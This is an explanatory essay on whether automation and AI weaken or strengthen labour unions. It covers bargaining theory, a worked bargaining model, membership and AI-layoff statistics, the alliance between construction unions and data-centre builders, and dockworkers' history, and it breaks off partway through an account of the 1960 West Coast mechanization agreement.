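# Whether automation and AI reduce the need for labour unions, and how unions' role could change if machines take over many tasks

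## What unions do and how technology could affect them

A labour union is an organisation of workers that negotiates with employers over pay, hours and working conditions. Workers bargain together because an employer can usually do without one worker who asks for more money, but seldom without all of them at once. Automation and artificial intelligence (AI) can do work that union members used to do, which may leave a union with fewer members and make the remaining ones easier to do without. They also change what the remaining jobs are like, how closely managers can watch workers and how much money there is to divide, and workers have long wanted unions to negotiate over these things. People therefore disagree about whether automation and AI make unions less necessary.

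### Agreements and strikes

In collective bargaining, an organisation representing workers negotiates pay and conditions with an employer or group of employers. In the United States, this normally begins after most of the voters in a workplace, or in a defined group of jobs, choose a union in an election run by a federal agency. The union then represents everyone in the group, including those who voted against it. The employer must bargain in good faith but does not have to agree to anything. If the two sides reach a deal, union members usually vote on it, and it binds both sides for a fixed term, often about three years.

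When workers think the employer has broken the union contract, they can file a grievance, a formal complaint that managers and union officials first try to settle themselves. If they fail, the case can go to arbitration, where a neutral outsider makes a binding ruling. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* describes how managers at the news company Politico introduced inaccurate AI reporting tools without the union's permission. The reporters forced the company into arbitration, and management dismantled the tools. At ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, the contract requires managers to notify the union and negotiate before they deploy new AI tools. This gives workers a chance to object beforehand but not a veto, since negotiations can end without agreement.

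A strike is a collective refusal to work. The strikers lose pay, the employer loses output, and each side hopes the other will give in first. Much of the effect of strikes comes from the threat alone, because both sides negotiate knowing what they would lose in a stoppage. Bargaining power, meaning how much a side can gain in a negotiation, depends on what each side would lose without a deal. An employer whose machines can keep the business running during a strike would lose less, so the union has less bargaining power.

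### The two faces of unions

The best-known account of what unions do comes from the American economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff. In *The Two Faces of Unionism* (1979) and their book *What Do Unions Do?* (1984), they argued that economists had concentrated on one side of unions and neglected the other.

The "monopoly" face is the one economists knew well. A union that controls the supply of labour to an employer can push pay above the market level. As a result, customers pay more, owners earn less, or the employer hires fewer people. If the employer earns a rent, which is income above what is needed to keep investors from going elsewhere, a union can claim part of it without driving them away. If there is no rent, higher pay is more likely to lead to job losses. In 2025 the median full-time union member in the United States earned $1,404 a week and the median non-union worker $1,174,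 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). That gap does not measure how much unions raise pay, because members and non-members also differ in occupation, industry, age, region and firm size.

The second face is collective voice. A worker who dislikes a job can quit, but quitting tells the employer little about what was wrong, and threatening to quit is not credible when there is no comparable job to go to. Complaining alone is risky, and where the problem affects everyone, such as the speed of a production line or the software that scores each employee, the person who complains takes all the risk but gets only a share of the benefit. A union spreads the risk. Freeman and Medoff considered voice essential where workers have no "meaningful opportunities for individual exit", and they argued that good managers respond to it in ways that can raise productivity. In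 a later interview with Five Books, Freeman called voice the stronger and more important face in the long run.

David Lewin, a scholar of labour relations, points out that Freeman and Medoff criticised the employee committees of the 1920s for lacking power, yet say too little about power in their own theory. He also doubts that the benefits of voice outweigh the costs of the monopoly face. Economists have argued over that balance for forty years, and *How Credible Is Trade Union Research* reviews more than 2,000 estimates of unions' effects on productivity and other outcomes. For automation, Lewin's point about power matters most, because managers can listen to workers' views on a new machine and then install it unchanged.

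Freeman and Medoff also extended voice to politics. Unions campaign for laws that cover non-members too. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, backs several bills on AI at work, including a No Robot Bosses Act, but Axios found that Congress had made little progress on the subject.

### Need and power

Automation can increase workers' need for a union while reducing the union's ability to win concessions. If a call centre with 200 staff installs software that answers routine calls, the staff have more reason to want a union, because they have a stake in who loses their job, how much severance pay they get, and whether the same software will grade the people who stay. But a strike would hurt the company less than before, because most callers would still get an answer. The reverse can also happen. A dozen scarce, well-paid technicians who keep an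 automated plant running may see little use for a union, though they could shut the plant by walking out together.

Marty Manley, a former union organiser and assistant US labour secretary, thinks AI makes it more urgent for American workers to have a say in how companies use technology. But in an essay for American Compass, a conservative think tank, Manley argues that traditional unions "cannot help much". They have few members in private companies, and American law lets them bargain, at best, with one company at a time, so a company that agrees to limits on a new technology has to compete with rivals that have agreed to none.

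Software engineers' need for unions and their bargaining power are both shifting. For years they could leave a bad employer for another, and few saw the point of a union. Tim Newman of TechEquity, an advocacy group, told Axios that high wages and perks had given such workers an "illusion of protection", which layoffs have now broken. Sean Fern, an engineer and union member, reported a "large groundswell" of organising. Both want unions to grow, so their accounts are better evidence of a change in mood than of its size. That change is still evidence about whether engineers need unions. An engineer who has become easier to replace has more use for a union but, for the same reason, less bargaining power.

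Keeping the questions apart also helps prevent a common misreading of membership figures. A fall in membership may mean that workers no longer want unions, that they want them but cannot get them, or that employment has grown in places where unions were never established.

### Membership and coverage

Union density is the share of employees who are union members. Bargaining coverage is the share whose pay or conditions are set by a collective agreement, whether or not they are members. The two are close in the United States, where the Bureau of Labor Statistics put density at 10.0% in 2025 and the share of workers with union representation at 11.2%. The difference is 1.8 million people who work under a union contract but have not joined the union. Density was much higher in the public sector (32.9%) than in the private sector (5.9%). CEPR, a left-leaning research centre in Washington, put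 coverage at 36.4% in the public sector and 6.8% in the private sector.

Private-sector union density peaked at about 35% in 1954, according to Manley. For the whole workforce, comparable figures begin in 1983, when density was 20.1% and unions had 17.7 million members. By 2025 they had 14.7 million. The loss of three million members explains only a small part of the fall in density. Had membership stayed at 17.7 million, density would still have dropped to about 12%, because the number of employees grew and unions failed to organise enough of the new jobs. Headcounts can also overstate gains. In *Union membership rose in 2025*, EPI, a think tank close to the unions, celebrated 16.5 million workers with union representation, the most in 16 years and 463,000 more than in 2024, but their share of the workforce rose only from 11.1% to 11.2%.

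Other rich countries look very different. In Sweden, roughly two-thirds of employees belong to a union, and collective agreements cover nearly nine in ten. In France, only about one in ten belongs, yet agreements cover nearly everybody. French unions and employers' associations negotiate for whole industries, a practice called sectoral bargaining, and the government extends the agreements to firms that took no part. Low union membership therefore does not by itself show that collective agreements are rare.

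### How far machines have taken over tasks

Task displacement is the transfer of tasks from workers to machines or software. It may shrink a job without ending it. Manley cites research suggesting that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, will affect at least a tenth of the tasks done by 80% of American workers, and most of the tasks done by about 20%. Those figures do not show how many jobs will be lost. When cash machines took over the counting of banknotes, each bank branch needed fewer tellers, but banks opened more branches, and the number of American tellers rose from about 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010. An assessment of automation's effect on tellers made in 2010 would have missed the later decline. Customers began to bank on their phones, branches became less necessary, and by 2024 only about 347,000 full-time teller jobs were left.

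Mass task displacement would mean that machines took over much of the work in many occupations within the same few years. A teller whose branch closes can look for other office work, but if most office work is shrinking at once, displaced workers have no obvious place to go. Freeman and Medoff thought voice mattered most for workers in that position.

The United States had not reached that point by late 2026. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* that unemployment was 4.0% that month, the lowest since January 2025. The figure is less reassuring than it seems because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. Rainey (2026) notes in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 that month and by a million over the year. With lower immigration, the economy also needs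 fewer new jobs to keep unemployment down. A rate of 4.0% rules out mass unemployment, but particular occupations could still have lost many jobs.

A more direct measure is a count by economists at the bank Goldman Sachs, who found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, notes that the count includes only announced layoffs. It therefore misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include cuts that had other causes, and Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, warns against blaming AI alone. Even if all these layoffs were in the United States, they would amount to about one for every 700 employees there over three and a half years.

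AI-related job cuts have not risen steadily. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced job cuts citing AI in May 2026, about 40% of all cuts that month, and 1,265 in October. Goldman's modelling, which tries to capture more than announced layoffs, put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June. The harm to workers who lose their jobs can last. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that these workers take about five weeks longer to find a new job, and that those aged 35 and over fare worst.

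Unions may have lost few members to AI so far, because several of the fields where these losses fall have few union members in America. Goldman sees the losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, and a Goldman memo from late October added finance, telecommunications and administrative services. Unions represent 4.4% of workers in computer occupations and 1.1% in finance, according to Axios, so most of the people losing such jobs probably had no union agreement to invoke. Industrial robots, by contrast, went into factories where many workers already belonged to unions. AI may even have added work in trades where unions are comparatively strong. Goldman estimates that the building of data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, has lifted construction employment 319,000 above its trend since 2022, and Manley puts union membership among craft workers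 in commercial construction at 18%. However, that work ends when the buildings are finished.

Workers' share of national income has also been falling. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income earned from production in the country (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). The share was 51.4% a year earlier (Fortune, 2026). Most of the decline came before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The share peaked at 58.4% in 1970 and was already down to 51.7% in 2022, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*, an official series going back to 1929. The drop over the past year is steep, but the share also fell by almost three points between 2020 and 2022, before companies had much generative AI to use.

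ITIF, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of technology, objects that capitalists do not receive all the income that does not go to employees. Some of it is the rent that homeowners would receive if they let out their own homes, which the national accounts count as income. Rental income grew by 92% from 2015 to early 2026, while wages and salaries grew by 68%. This explains part of the fall in employees' share of income, but corporate profits also rose, from 6% of gross domestic income in 1980 to nearly 12% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Fortune. That increase is almost as large as the fall in employees' share over the same period, and a union can try to bargain over profits but not over a homeowner's notional rent.

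## The arguments over whether workers still need unions and whether unions still have power

The claim that workers no longer need unions is older than generative AI and rests mainly on competition. If employers have to compete for staff, workers with bad jobs can leave for better ones, and the threat of leaving puts pressure on employers as the threat of a strike used to. Technology strengthens the argument, because apps and websites make it easier for workers to find another job, see what it pays and choose their own hours. A separate claim is that unions have lost their power, and many of the people who make it regret that loss.

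### Whether competition can replace a union

Law & Liberty's *Are Labor Unions Outmoded Institutions?*, from early 2020, describes unions as cartels because they stop employers from dealing with individual workers and stop workers from competing with one another, which antitrust law would forbid if companies did it. It rejects union defenders' claim that a single worker is at a disadvantage against a corporation, arguing that no such disadvantage exists in a competitive market. The article says that few Americans still worked in factories, many worked from home, unemployment was at a record low, and employers often offered lavish benefits to attract people. It adds that Uber and Lyft drivers could decide when and for whom to work, and that most preferred this to becoming employees whom a union could represent.

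Much of that evidence depended on when the article appeared. Within weeks, the pandemic had put millions of Americans out of work, and the freedom to quit does little to help workers when few employers are hiring. Workers' preference for flexible hours also doesn't settle whether they need unions, since a driver can want both to choose her own hours and to earn more per trip.

In *Unionizing Isn't the Only Way to Restore Workers' Bargaining Power* (2022), Daniel Altman, chief economist of Instawork, an app businesses use to hire hourly staff, argues that negotiators benefit from having few competitors on their own side and many on the other. Unions once gave workers this advantage by letting thousands of them bargain as one. Since then, union membership has fallen, trade has added millions of competing workers abroad, and mergers have reduced the number of employers. The number of US workers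 per employer rose from 14.4 in 1986 to 16.7 in 2019. Altman credits unions with raising pay by 10% to 20% over comparable non-union jobs, but thinks organising is too difficult for most workers to count on. He would rather increase the number of employers bidding for each worker through online marketplaces where people can pick shifts from many businesses.

Altman's evidence is that pay on Instawork in 2022 was typically $6.40 an hour, or 44%, above the minimum wage. But the minimum wage is a poor comparison, because many hourly jobs paid well above it that year, when there were almost twice as many job openings as unemployed people. It would be fairer to compare Instawork's pay with what the same workers could have earned elsewhere in the same city. Altman's own rule also weakens his argument, because a marketplace that shows workers more employers also gives employers a larger pool of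 workers, which he lists among its benefits for business. Which side gains more depends on which was short of options before.

Economists use the word monopsony for a labour market in which employers can pay below what workers produce because workers have few good alternatives. Suppose a town has one hospital, which employs ten nurses at $40 an hour. To attract an eleventh it must offer $42, and because it can't easily pay her more than the others, it would have to raise everyone's pay. Hiring her would then add $62 an hour to the wage bill, made up of her own $42 and $2 more for each of the other ten. If her work is worth $55 an hour to the hospital, it won't hire her, and the town has fewer nurses on lower pay than it would if several hospitals competed. If a union contract instead sets the rate at $42 for everyone, hiring the eleventh nurse adds only $42, and the hospital hires her. In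 this case the "cartel" raises both pay and employment. If the union pushed the rate above $55, the hospital would no longer hire her.

Altman's figures give some support to both sides on how common such towns are. He says that concentration among employers has reduced pay in manufacturing, retail and healthcare, and may account for up to two-thirds of the rise in wage inequality in American workplaces over two decades. But his national ratio of workers to employers is a poor guide to how many hospitals a particular nurse can reach. A phone app can help her find a job fifty miles away, but she would still have to drive there every day.

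AI could reduce monopsony by making more work possible from home, or increase it by removing jobs in several occupations at once, which would leave workers with fewer other jobs to move to.

### Pay information and job changes

Workers used to depend on unions to find out what others earned. Many can now look this up themselves, partly because governments have made employers publish pay information. Colorado began requiring pay ranges in job adverts in 2021, and about a dozen other states have followed, according to Bloomberg Law's *How Colorado's Salary Laws Sparked a Global Push for Open Pay* (2026). If workers were weak because they lacked this information, their pay should rise once they have it.

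Pay did rise in one careful study, *The Impact of Pay Transparency in Job Postings on the Labor Market* (Arnold, Quach and Taska, 2025), which compared wages before and after pay transparency laws took effect, both where they applied and where they did not. The share of adverts that gave a salary rose by 30 percentage points, and wages rose by 1.3% to 3.6%. Pay also rose for people who already had jobs and at firms that had always advertised salaries, which suggests that employers were competing harder. This is good evidence for Altman's approach, though the gain is much smaller than the 10% to 20% he credits to unions.

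Pay information shared between colleagues had the opposite effect. Since 2004, 18 states and the District of Columbia have stopped employers from punishing workers who discuss their pay. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson (2023) found in *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency* that these laws reduced wages by about 2%. They argue that if an employer gives one person a raise, it now expects everybody else to hear about it and ask for the same, so it can truthfully tell the first person that it can't afford to agree. Workers find the refusal credible and ask for less. At the extreme, the firm sets one low wage for everybody, as a monopsonist would.

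Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson estimate that wages fell by 3.2% for workers with four-year college degrees and by 2.5% in occupations with below-average unionisation, but that the fall was negligible for workers without degrees and in more unionised occupations. They warn that these groups also differ in other ways. In their review of nine studies from five countries, wages similarly fell by around 2% where few workers have union agreements and changed little or not at all where many do.

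The theory behind this result is that workers under a collective agreement already could not negotiate individual raises, so they had no individual advantage to lose. The result therefore does not prove that unions protect workers from the harm.

The two findings are consistent because workers can use the two kinds of pay information differently. A worker who learns that another company pays more can threaten to move there, while one who learns that a colleague earns more can only ask for the same pay. Her employer can refuse on the grounds that everyone else would then need a raise too. That argument doesn't work against a union, which is already asking for a raise for everyone. Pay information can therefore replace some of what unions do where workers have other employers to go to, but much less of it where they don't.

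### Safer work and the gains from AI

Automation can also make work safer, and unsafe work was one of the reasons people joined unions. A robot that lifts car doors protects workers' backs. But managers still decide how fast people must work beside the robot, and software can create new hazards. Some American hospitals, for example, introduced algorithms that calculate how many hours of nursing each patient needs, which affects how many nurses are on a shift. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu, 2026) reports nurses' objections that the software missed things an experienced nurse would see, endangering patients. Looking up salaries doesn't help a nurse who thinks a shift is understaffed, and quitting would leave the shift with even fewer nurses.

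Many workers also want a say over software that monitors and disciplines them. In an AFL-CIO survey of 1,200 workers, 95% wanted people rather than AI to make decisions about hiring, firing and pay. The federation has an interest in that answer, and few workers would say they want AI to fire them. The survey is evidence that workers want rules, which could come from laws as well as from unions. Hsu notes that such laws exist only in some states and cities so far.

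Machines that produce more can fund higher wages, but their owners have no need to share the gains unless workers have some way to insist. Marty Manley, the former union organiser whose essay appeared in American Compass, once operated a machine that cut turbine blades in a defence plant. When an older colleague feared that computerised tools would kill union jobs, Manley reassured him that "machines that make more can pay more". Manley thinks workers today seldom know how large the gains from a new tool are, let alone have a say in dividing them.

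IPPR, a left-leaning British think tank, makes the same point about whole economies in *Strike while AI is hot*. It argues that companies can use AI to help workers, make their jobs worse or replace them, and that the outcome depends partly on how much influence workers have when a company adopts it. Competition between employers may well raise pay for workers whose skills AI makes more valuable, but it is little help to people whose tasks the software takes over, because rival employers have no reason to bid for them.

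### A model of bargaining with machines

Even people who agree that workers need unions may doubt that unions can still help them. Hamilton Nolan, a labour journalist, argued in early 2026 that AI is "shrinking the sphere of economic life" in which unions can hope to help people, and that this sphere will eventually be too small to matter to most people. Nolan began with writers, whose work helped train the models that may replace them, and went on to architects, lawyers, scientists and teachers. Benjamin Fong quotes the passage in a reply, *Let's Not Confuse Labor's Problems with White-Collar AI Doomerism* (2026). One of Nolan's readers went further and suggested that technology may be "dissolving the relationship of mutual necessity between capital and labor".

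Mutual necessity is something one can put into numbers. Suppose a company takes in revenue V each day, and for simplicity has no costs except wages. During a strike, machines keep a share *a* of that revenue coming in. The strikers, between them, can earn *s* a day elsewhere. If the two sides agree, they have V to divide. If they don't, the company has *a*V and the workers have *s*. An agreement is therefore worth (1 − *a*)V − *s* more than a strike, and the two sides bargain over this gain. The workers get the *s* that they could have had anyway, plus a share β of the gain, which gives a daily wage bill of

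W = s + β[(1 − a)V − s]

Economists call this Nash bargaining, after the mathematician John Nash. The share β covers everything else that affects the outcome, such as how long each side can hold out. Suppose the company has ten workers, V is 100, *s* is 20 and β is 0.5, so the sides split the gain equally.

| Situation | V | a | s | Workers | Wage bill | Pay per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
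| A strike stops everything | 100 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 60 | 6 |
| Machines keep half running | 100 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 35 | 3.5 |
| Machines keep four-fifths running | 100 | 0.8 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Revenue doubles, machines keep half running | 200 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 60 | 6 |
| Two workers left, a strike stops everything | 100 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 52 | 26 |
| Two workers left, machines keep four-fifths running | 100 | 0.8 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 6 |

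In the first three rows, nobody loses a job and the company earns as much as before, but the wage bill falls from 60 to 20. At 20, the workers get only what they could earn elsewhere, so the union adds nothing to their pay. If *a* rises above 0.8, the company does better without these workers than by matching their outside earnings, so it cuts their jobs.

The fourth row tests Manley's remark about machines that make more. The new equipment doubles revenue, but it would also keep half of the larger total coming in during a strike. Workers can still stop only 100 of revenue, so their pay does not change and the owner keeps the whole gain. In this model, workers share in higher productivity only when (1 − *a*)V rises, that is, when a strike would stop more revenue than before.

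Next, suppose that automation removes eight of the ten jobs, and that the two remaining technicians can still stop all production. Their outside earnings are 4 between them, so the wage bill is 4 + 0.5 × (100 − 4) = 52, and each gets 26 instead of 6, even though the union has lost four-fifths of its members. In this model, workers have power because they are indispensable, and the number of members has no effect of its own. If the machines could keep four-fifths of revenue coming in without the technicians, as in the last row, each would earn 6, the same as before automation.

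The model treats *a* as fixed, although an automated plant may run for a week without its technicians and break down in the second month. It also leaves out the cost of the machines and assumes that the union's members stick together. Most importantly, it covers only what workers can get by stopping work. Nissim and Simon (2021), in *The future of labor unions in the age of automation*, name a mass membership and the ability to stop production as two traditional sources of union power. A large membership brings in dues and votes, which two technicians can't supply however well they are paid.

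The technicians' gains also do nothing for the eight people who left. Nolan was concerned with how many people unions can help, and the example supports him on that point, because a union can become stronger for each member while mattering to fewer people.

### A simulation of unions and AI

*Reskilling is not always the answer*, a 2026 paper written for psychologists who advise companies on hiring, training and job design, uses a simulation to reach a bleaker conclusion. It tracks how much AI an organisation has adopted, how many people it employs and how much bargaining power they have over time. In the simulation, a steady technological push drives adoption, and companies' search for savings speeds it up. Workers resist, and their resistance depends on their bargaining power, which depends on how many of them there are and how united they are. Each increase in adoption removes an equivalent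 amount of human work, and no new jobs appear.

In the simulation's basic run, bargaining power rises at first because insecurity brings workers together. It peaks after about 50 simulated years, then declines towards zero along with employment. This run sets the strength of union resistance at 70%. With no resistance, AI displaces all workers in half the time. With resistance above 100%, which represents a contract that bans automation outright, displacement never happens. Retraining has no effect on employment because retrained workers compete for the same shrinking number of jobs.

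The paper concludes that unions can prevent displacement, but only if they act before a tipping point. Each job lost to automation removes a worker who would have resisted the next round, so resistance weakens as automation spreads. A union that waits too long will have too few members left to stop the process.

The researchers present the simulation as a way to see what follows from a set of assumptions. Two of those assumptions produce most of the result, and one is that the number of jobs is fixed. If AI removes jobs and nothing replaces them, employment must fall. When the researchers let AI create more jobs than it displaced, people could stay fully employed if enough of them retrained. Whether AI creates that many jobs in reality depends largely on demand. Manley points out that when solar power became cheaper, people bought so much more of it that the industry added thousands of jobs.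 When food became cheaper, people did not eat much more, and farms needed fewer workers.

The other assumption ties bargaining power to headcount, and the two technicians show what is wrong with it. So does one of the paper's own examples. If AI replaced air traffic controllers at regional airports, the paper argues, the remaining controllers would have less power, because a strike would no longer paralyse the network. That is true, but the cause is that planes would keep flying without them, which is a rise in *a*. If AI instead replaced half the controllers at every airport and no plane could land without the other half, headcount would fall by half and a strike would be as damaging as ever. (American controllers may not legally strike, so the example is hypothetical in any case.)

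The 70% setting is also hard to defend because it comes from public approval of unions and their success rate in organising campaigns, neither of which measures how strongly workers can resist a new machine. Most private companies in the United States have no union.

The advice to act early is more convincing than the simulation. The bargaining model also has a tipping point, at *a* = 0.8, which depends on what the machines can do without the workers. A union that expects *a* to rise from 0 to 0.8 over the next ten years can get 60 a day now but only 20 later. It might sensibly accept less than 60 today in return for promises that still bind the company when the machines are better, such as job guarantees or severance pay. But a three-year contract runs out long before then, and the union may have nothing left to trade when it has to renew those promises. The simulation paper similarly concedes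 that a company that can replace an entire department with software may make the contract's protections obsolete.

### Bargaining with one company at a time

A company whose contract bans automation also has to compete with companies that have no such contract. New tools usually affect a whole industry, so Manley expects little from bargaining with one company at a time, which he thinks is the most American law allows.

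The bargaining model shows how such a victory can backfire. Suppose a union can either accept the machine that keeps half of production running, which would leave its members with 35, or strike to keep the machine out and hold on to 60. It strikes and wins, but the company's rivals then install the machine and cut their prices, and the company's revenue falls from 100 to 40. The wage bill is now 20 + 0.5 × (40 − 20) = 30, less than if the union had accepted the machine. If every company in the industry had been under the same ban, none could have used the machine to undercut the others, and the workers might have kept something close to 60. Customers would have missed out on the lower prices, though, and foreign competitors could still have undercut the whole industry.

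Manley slightly overstates the legal obstacle. American employers may bargain as a group if they choose to, as the Hollywood studios do, but a union can't force unwilling companies to join in. Manley acknowledges that unions have influenced technology where their agreements cover the leading companies in an industry. The United Auto Workers, for example, got car makers to retrain displaced workers, limit layoffs at some plants and share profits.

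Union membership rates fit this diagnosis. In utilities, which rarely face direct competitors, 17.8% of workers belong to a union, compared with 1.8% in restaurants and bars, where customers can easily go to a competitor. These industries also differ in other ways, such as how often people change jobs, so competition is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Unions also struggle to judge how a new technology will affect the jobs they are bargaining over. The internet at first helped travel agents find destinations more easily. Later it let customers book for themselves, and over two decades about 70% of travel agents' jobs disappeared. A union that had welcomed the internet in its first contract would have wanted very different terms by its third. Manley thinks this uncertainty, together with weak bargaining power, is why many unions become reflexively hostile to new technology.

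Organising more companies would help, but it is slow. By Manley's figures, private-sector unions organise between 40,000 and 90,000 workers a year, in a labour market of 135 million. Even at the higher rate, and without losing any existing members, they would need 15 years to raise density by one percentage point. Manley therefore looks mostly to other institutions, such as worker representatives on company boards.

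### How many members AI could cost

Fong accepts that American unions are in an existential crisis but denies that AI is the cause. He objects that Nolan's examples are nearly all white-collar professions, while most workers whom unions could organise are in other jobs. Fong argues that the damage would be limited even if AI eliminated 30% of jobs in "professional and related occupations", which he says is within the range that many business analysts predict for the next decade. Since 14.7% of these workers are in unions, unions would lose about 1.65 million members, and union density would fall from 10% to 8.9%.

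The 8.9% figure is arithmetically correct, but it depends on the unstated assumption that all the displaced professionals find other jobs and that none of those jobs are unionised. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, there were 37.7 million professional employees in 2025, of whom 5.5 million were union members. A 30% cut removes 11.3 million jobs and leaves unions with 13.0 million members in total. Dividing those 13.0 million by the original 146.7 million employees gives 8.9%. If none of the displaced people find another job, the number of employees falls too, and union density is about 9.6%.

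So union density is higher in the outcome that is worse for workers. This is a compositional effect, since people who lose their jobs and find no other work are no longer counted in the average. More than half of unionised professionals work in education, and another fifth are health professionals. Suppose that AI spared both fields and all 11.3 million losses fell on other professionals, such as programmers, engineers and lawyers, of whom only about 7% belong to unions. If those people found no other work, density would rise to 10.2%, even though 11.3 million people would be unemployed and unions would have some 800,000 fewer members.

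Fong is right that losses on this scale would not destroy American unions. But density is a poor test of Nolan's argument, which was about how many people unions can still help. A workplace union could not help those 11.3 million people whether density rose or fell. The calculation also shows how heavily union membership depends on teachers. A large fall in their number would reduce membership sharply, while AI could eliminate a great many jobs in writing, law and architecture with little effect on it.

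### The building trades and data centres

Fong remarks that the building trades might dispute the idea that AI is making unions obsolete. Many of their members are building data centres. Hsu (2026) reports in *Union electricians welcome data center boom* that Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, near Washington, gets close to half its work from data centres. Jimmy Herrera, a fourth-year apprentice, earned $43 an hour and had just gone up to 60 hours a week, with overtime at one and a half times or twice the normal rate. Levy (2026) reports in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* that a boilermakers' local in south-western Pennsylvania, where power plants had been closing, was putting together a class of more than 200 apprentices after recruiting none for four years.

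Both parts of the bargaining formula favour these workers. Machines can't yet wire a building, so *a* is close to zero, and every week of delay costs the owner a great deal. Electricians can also easily find work on another site, which raises *s*. If *s* doubled from 20 to 40 in the first row of the table, the wage bill would rise from 60 to 70 even if the union bargained no harder.

Membership has grown as well. ENR's *Despite 'Widespread Industry Disruption,' Unions Report Membership Growth* reports that North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), a federation with more than three million members in the United States and Canada, gained 47,198 members and a record 88,000 apprentices in 2025. Data centres were only part of the reason. In a NABTU statement, the federation's president, Sean McGarvey, credited training and federal infrastructure and energy policies, and Levy reports that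 he also points to power plants and to subsidised chip and battery factories. In the official survey, union density in American construction rose from 10.3% to 11.1% in 2025, though a one-year change in a survey of this size is weak evidence of a trend.

Even so, the gains are small compared with the losses Fong imagines. Ten years of growth at the 2025 rate would add about 470,000 members, less than a third of Fong's 1.65 million. Data centres made up only 2.3% of American construction spending in the spring of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026).

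Union members do not do all of this work, either. Don Slaiman, Local 26's political coordinator, says that its members build 97% of the data centres in its area. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union says it has members on more than 90% of projects nationwide, but that figure can include projects where most workers are not in a union. A contractors' association suggested to Levy that union members probably do about a third of the work, as in other commercial construction.

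The building trades also offer technology companies political support. Seven in ten Americans told Gallup they did not want an AI data centre in their area. Union members argue for the centres at council meetings, and in several states their unions have lobbied against restrictions. The bargaining model leaves out this use of a large membership. In return for this support, the unions have obtained project labour agreements, which set pay and conditions for all contractors on a site before work begins. NABTU (2026) announced the first such agreement under its national memorandum with OpenAI, for a data centre campus in Michigan.

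This alliance has divided the labour movement. National Nurses United has endorsed Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to halt data centre construction until Congress regulates AI at work, and the head of the flight attendants' union also wants a slowdown. The electricians' union has asked its 900,000 members to lobby against any halt. In June 2026 the AFL-CIO, to which both camps belong, called for data centres built with union labour and for more protection against AI at work. Bloomberg Law reports that the flight attendants' leader considered this inadequate. Mark McManus, the president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, defends the alliance by arguing that without the unions "the data centers would still be getting built". He is probably right, since most construction workers are not in a union and companies could hire them instead. But that also limits how much the unions can demand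 from the technology companies on behalf of other workers.

Slaiman argues that the work will last, because his union has contracts that run years ahead and the equipment inside the buildings will need regular upgrades. His colleague Chris Brooks, who first worked on a data centre in 1999, is less sure, and told Hsu that nothing lasts forever. Even a long boom would do little for the office workers Nolan had in mind. A laid-off copywriter would need an apprenticeship to do this work, and Herrera is still in his after four years.

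## Docks, from containers to semi-automated cranes

Electricians are doing well out of data centres partly because no machine can yet wire a building. Dockers, by contrast, have spent more than sixty years bargaining with employers who could buy machines to replace them. Their numbers have fallen steeply in that time, but an experienced docker on the American East Coast now earns $54 an hour before overtime.

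### A few workers at a chokepoint

Most manufactured goods that cross an ocean travel in containers, which are steel boxes of standard sizes, and pass through a small number of ports. About 24,000 people handle the containers at 14 ports from Massachusetts to Texas, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*. That is roughly one American worker in 7,000. If they stop work, ships queue offshore, and factories and shops soon run short of parts and stock.

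The West Coast has a separate union, now called the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU). In 1938 the federal labour board decided that the entire coast should count as one bargaining unit, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977) recounts. One contract covers the whole coast, so a shipping line can't easily escape a strike by sending its ship to the next port. Dockers therefore avoid the problem Marty Manley sees in bargaining with one company at a time.

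Even a small group within a port can have this power. In November 2026 about 250 watchmen at Los Angeles and Long Beach, some 2% of the workers there, were negotiating a new contract. They inspect trucks and employees at the terminal gates. Their employers said a strike would disrupt terminals handling about 85% of Long Beach's cargo and 33% of Los Angeles's, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026). The two sides extended the old contract to November 20 and kept talking. Technology was not among the reported issues, but the case shows that automating a terminal's cranes need not end dockers' power, because somebody still has to let the trucks in.

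The damage a dock strike does also gives governments a reason to stop it. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, a president can ask a court to suspend a strike for 80 days. Richard Nixon did this on the West Coast in 1971. Joe Biden declined to do it on the East Coast in 2024, which left the union free to continue striking.

### What the West Coast union sold in 1960

Before containers, gangs of longshoremen (dockers) moved cargo piece by piece, and their rules and customs kept the gangs large. Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* describes eight-man crews in which four men worked while the other four drank coffee and played cards. Longshoremen had also struck repeatedly to keep each crane load below 2,100 pounds.

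By the late 1950s the ILWU's leaders, headed by Harry Bridges, had concluded that they could delay the machines but not stop them, so they decided to trade work rules for money and security. This led to the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of October 18, 1960. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) sets out the terms.

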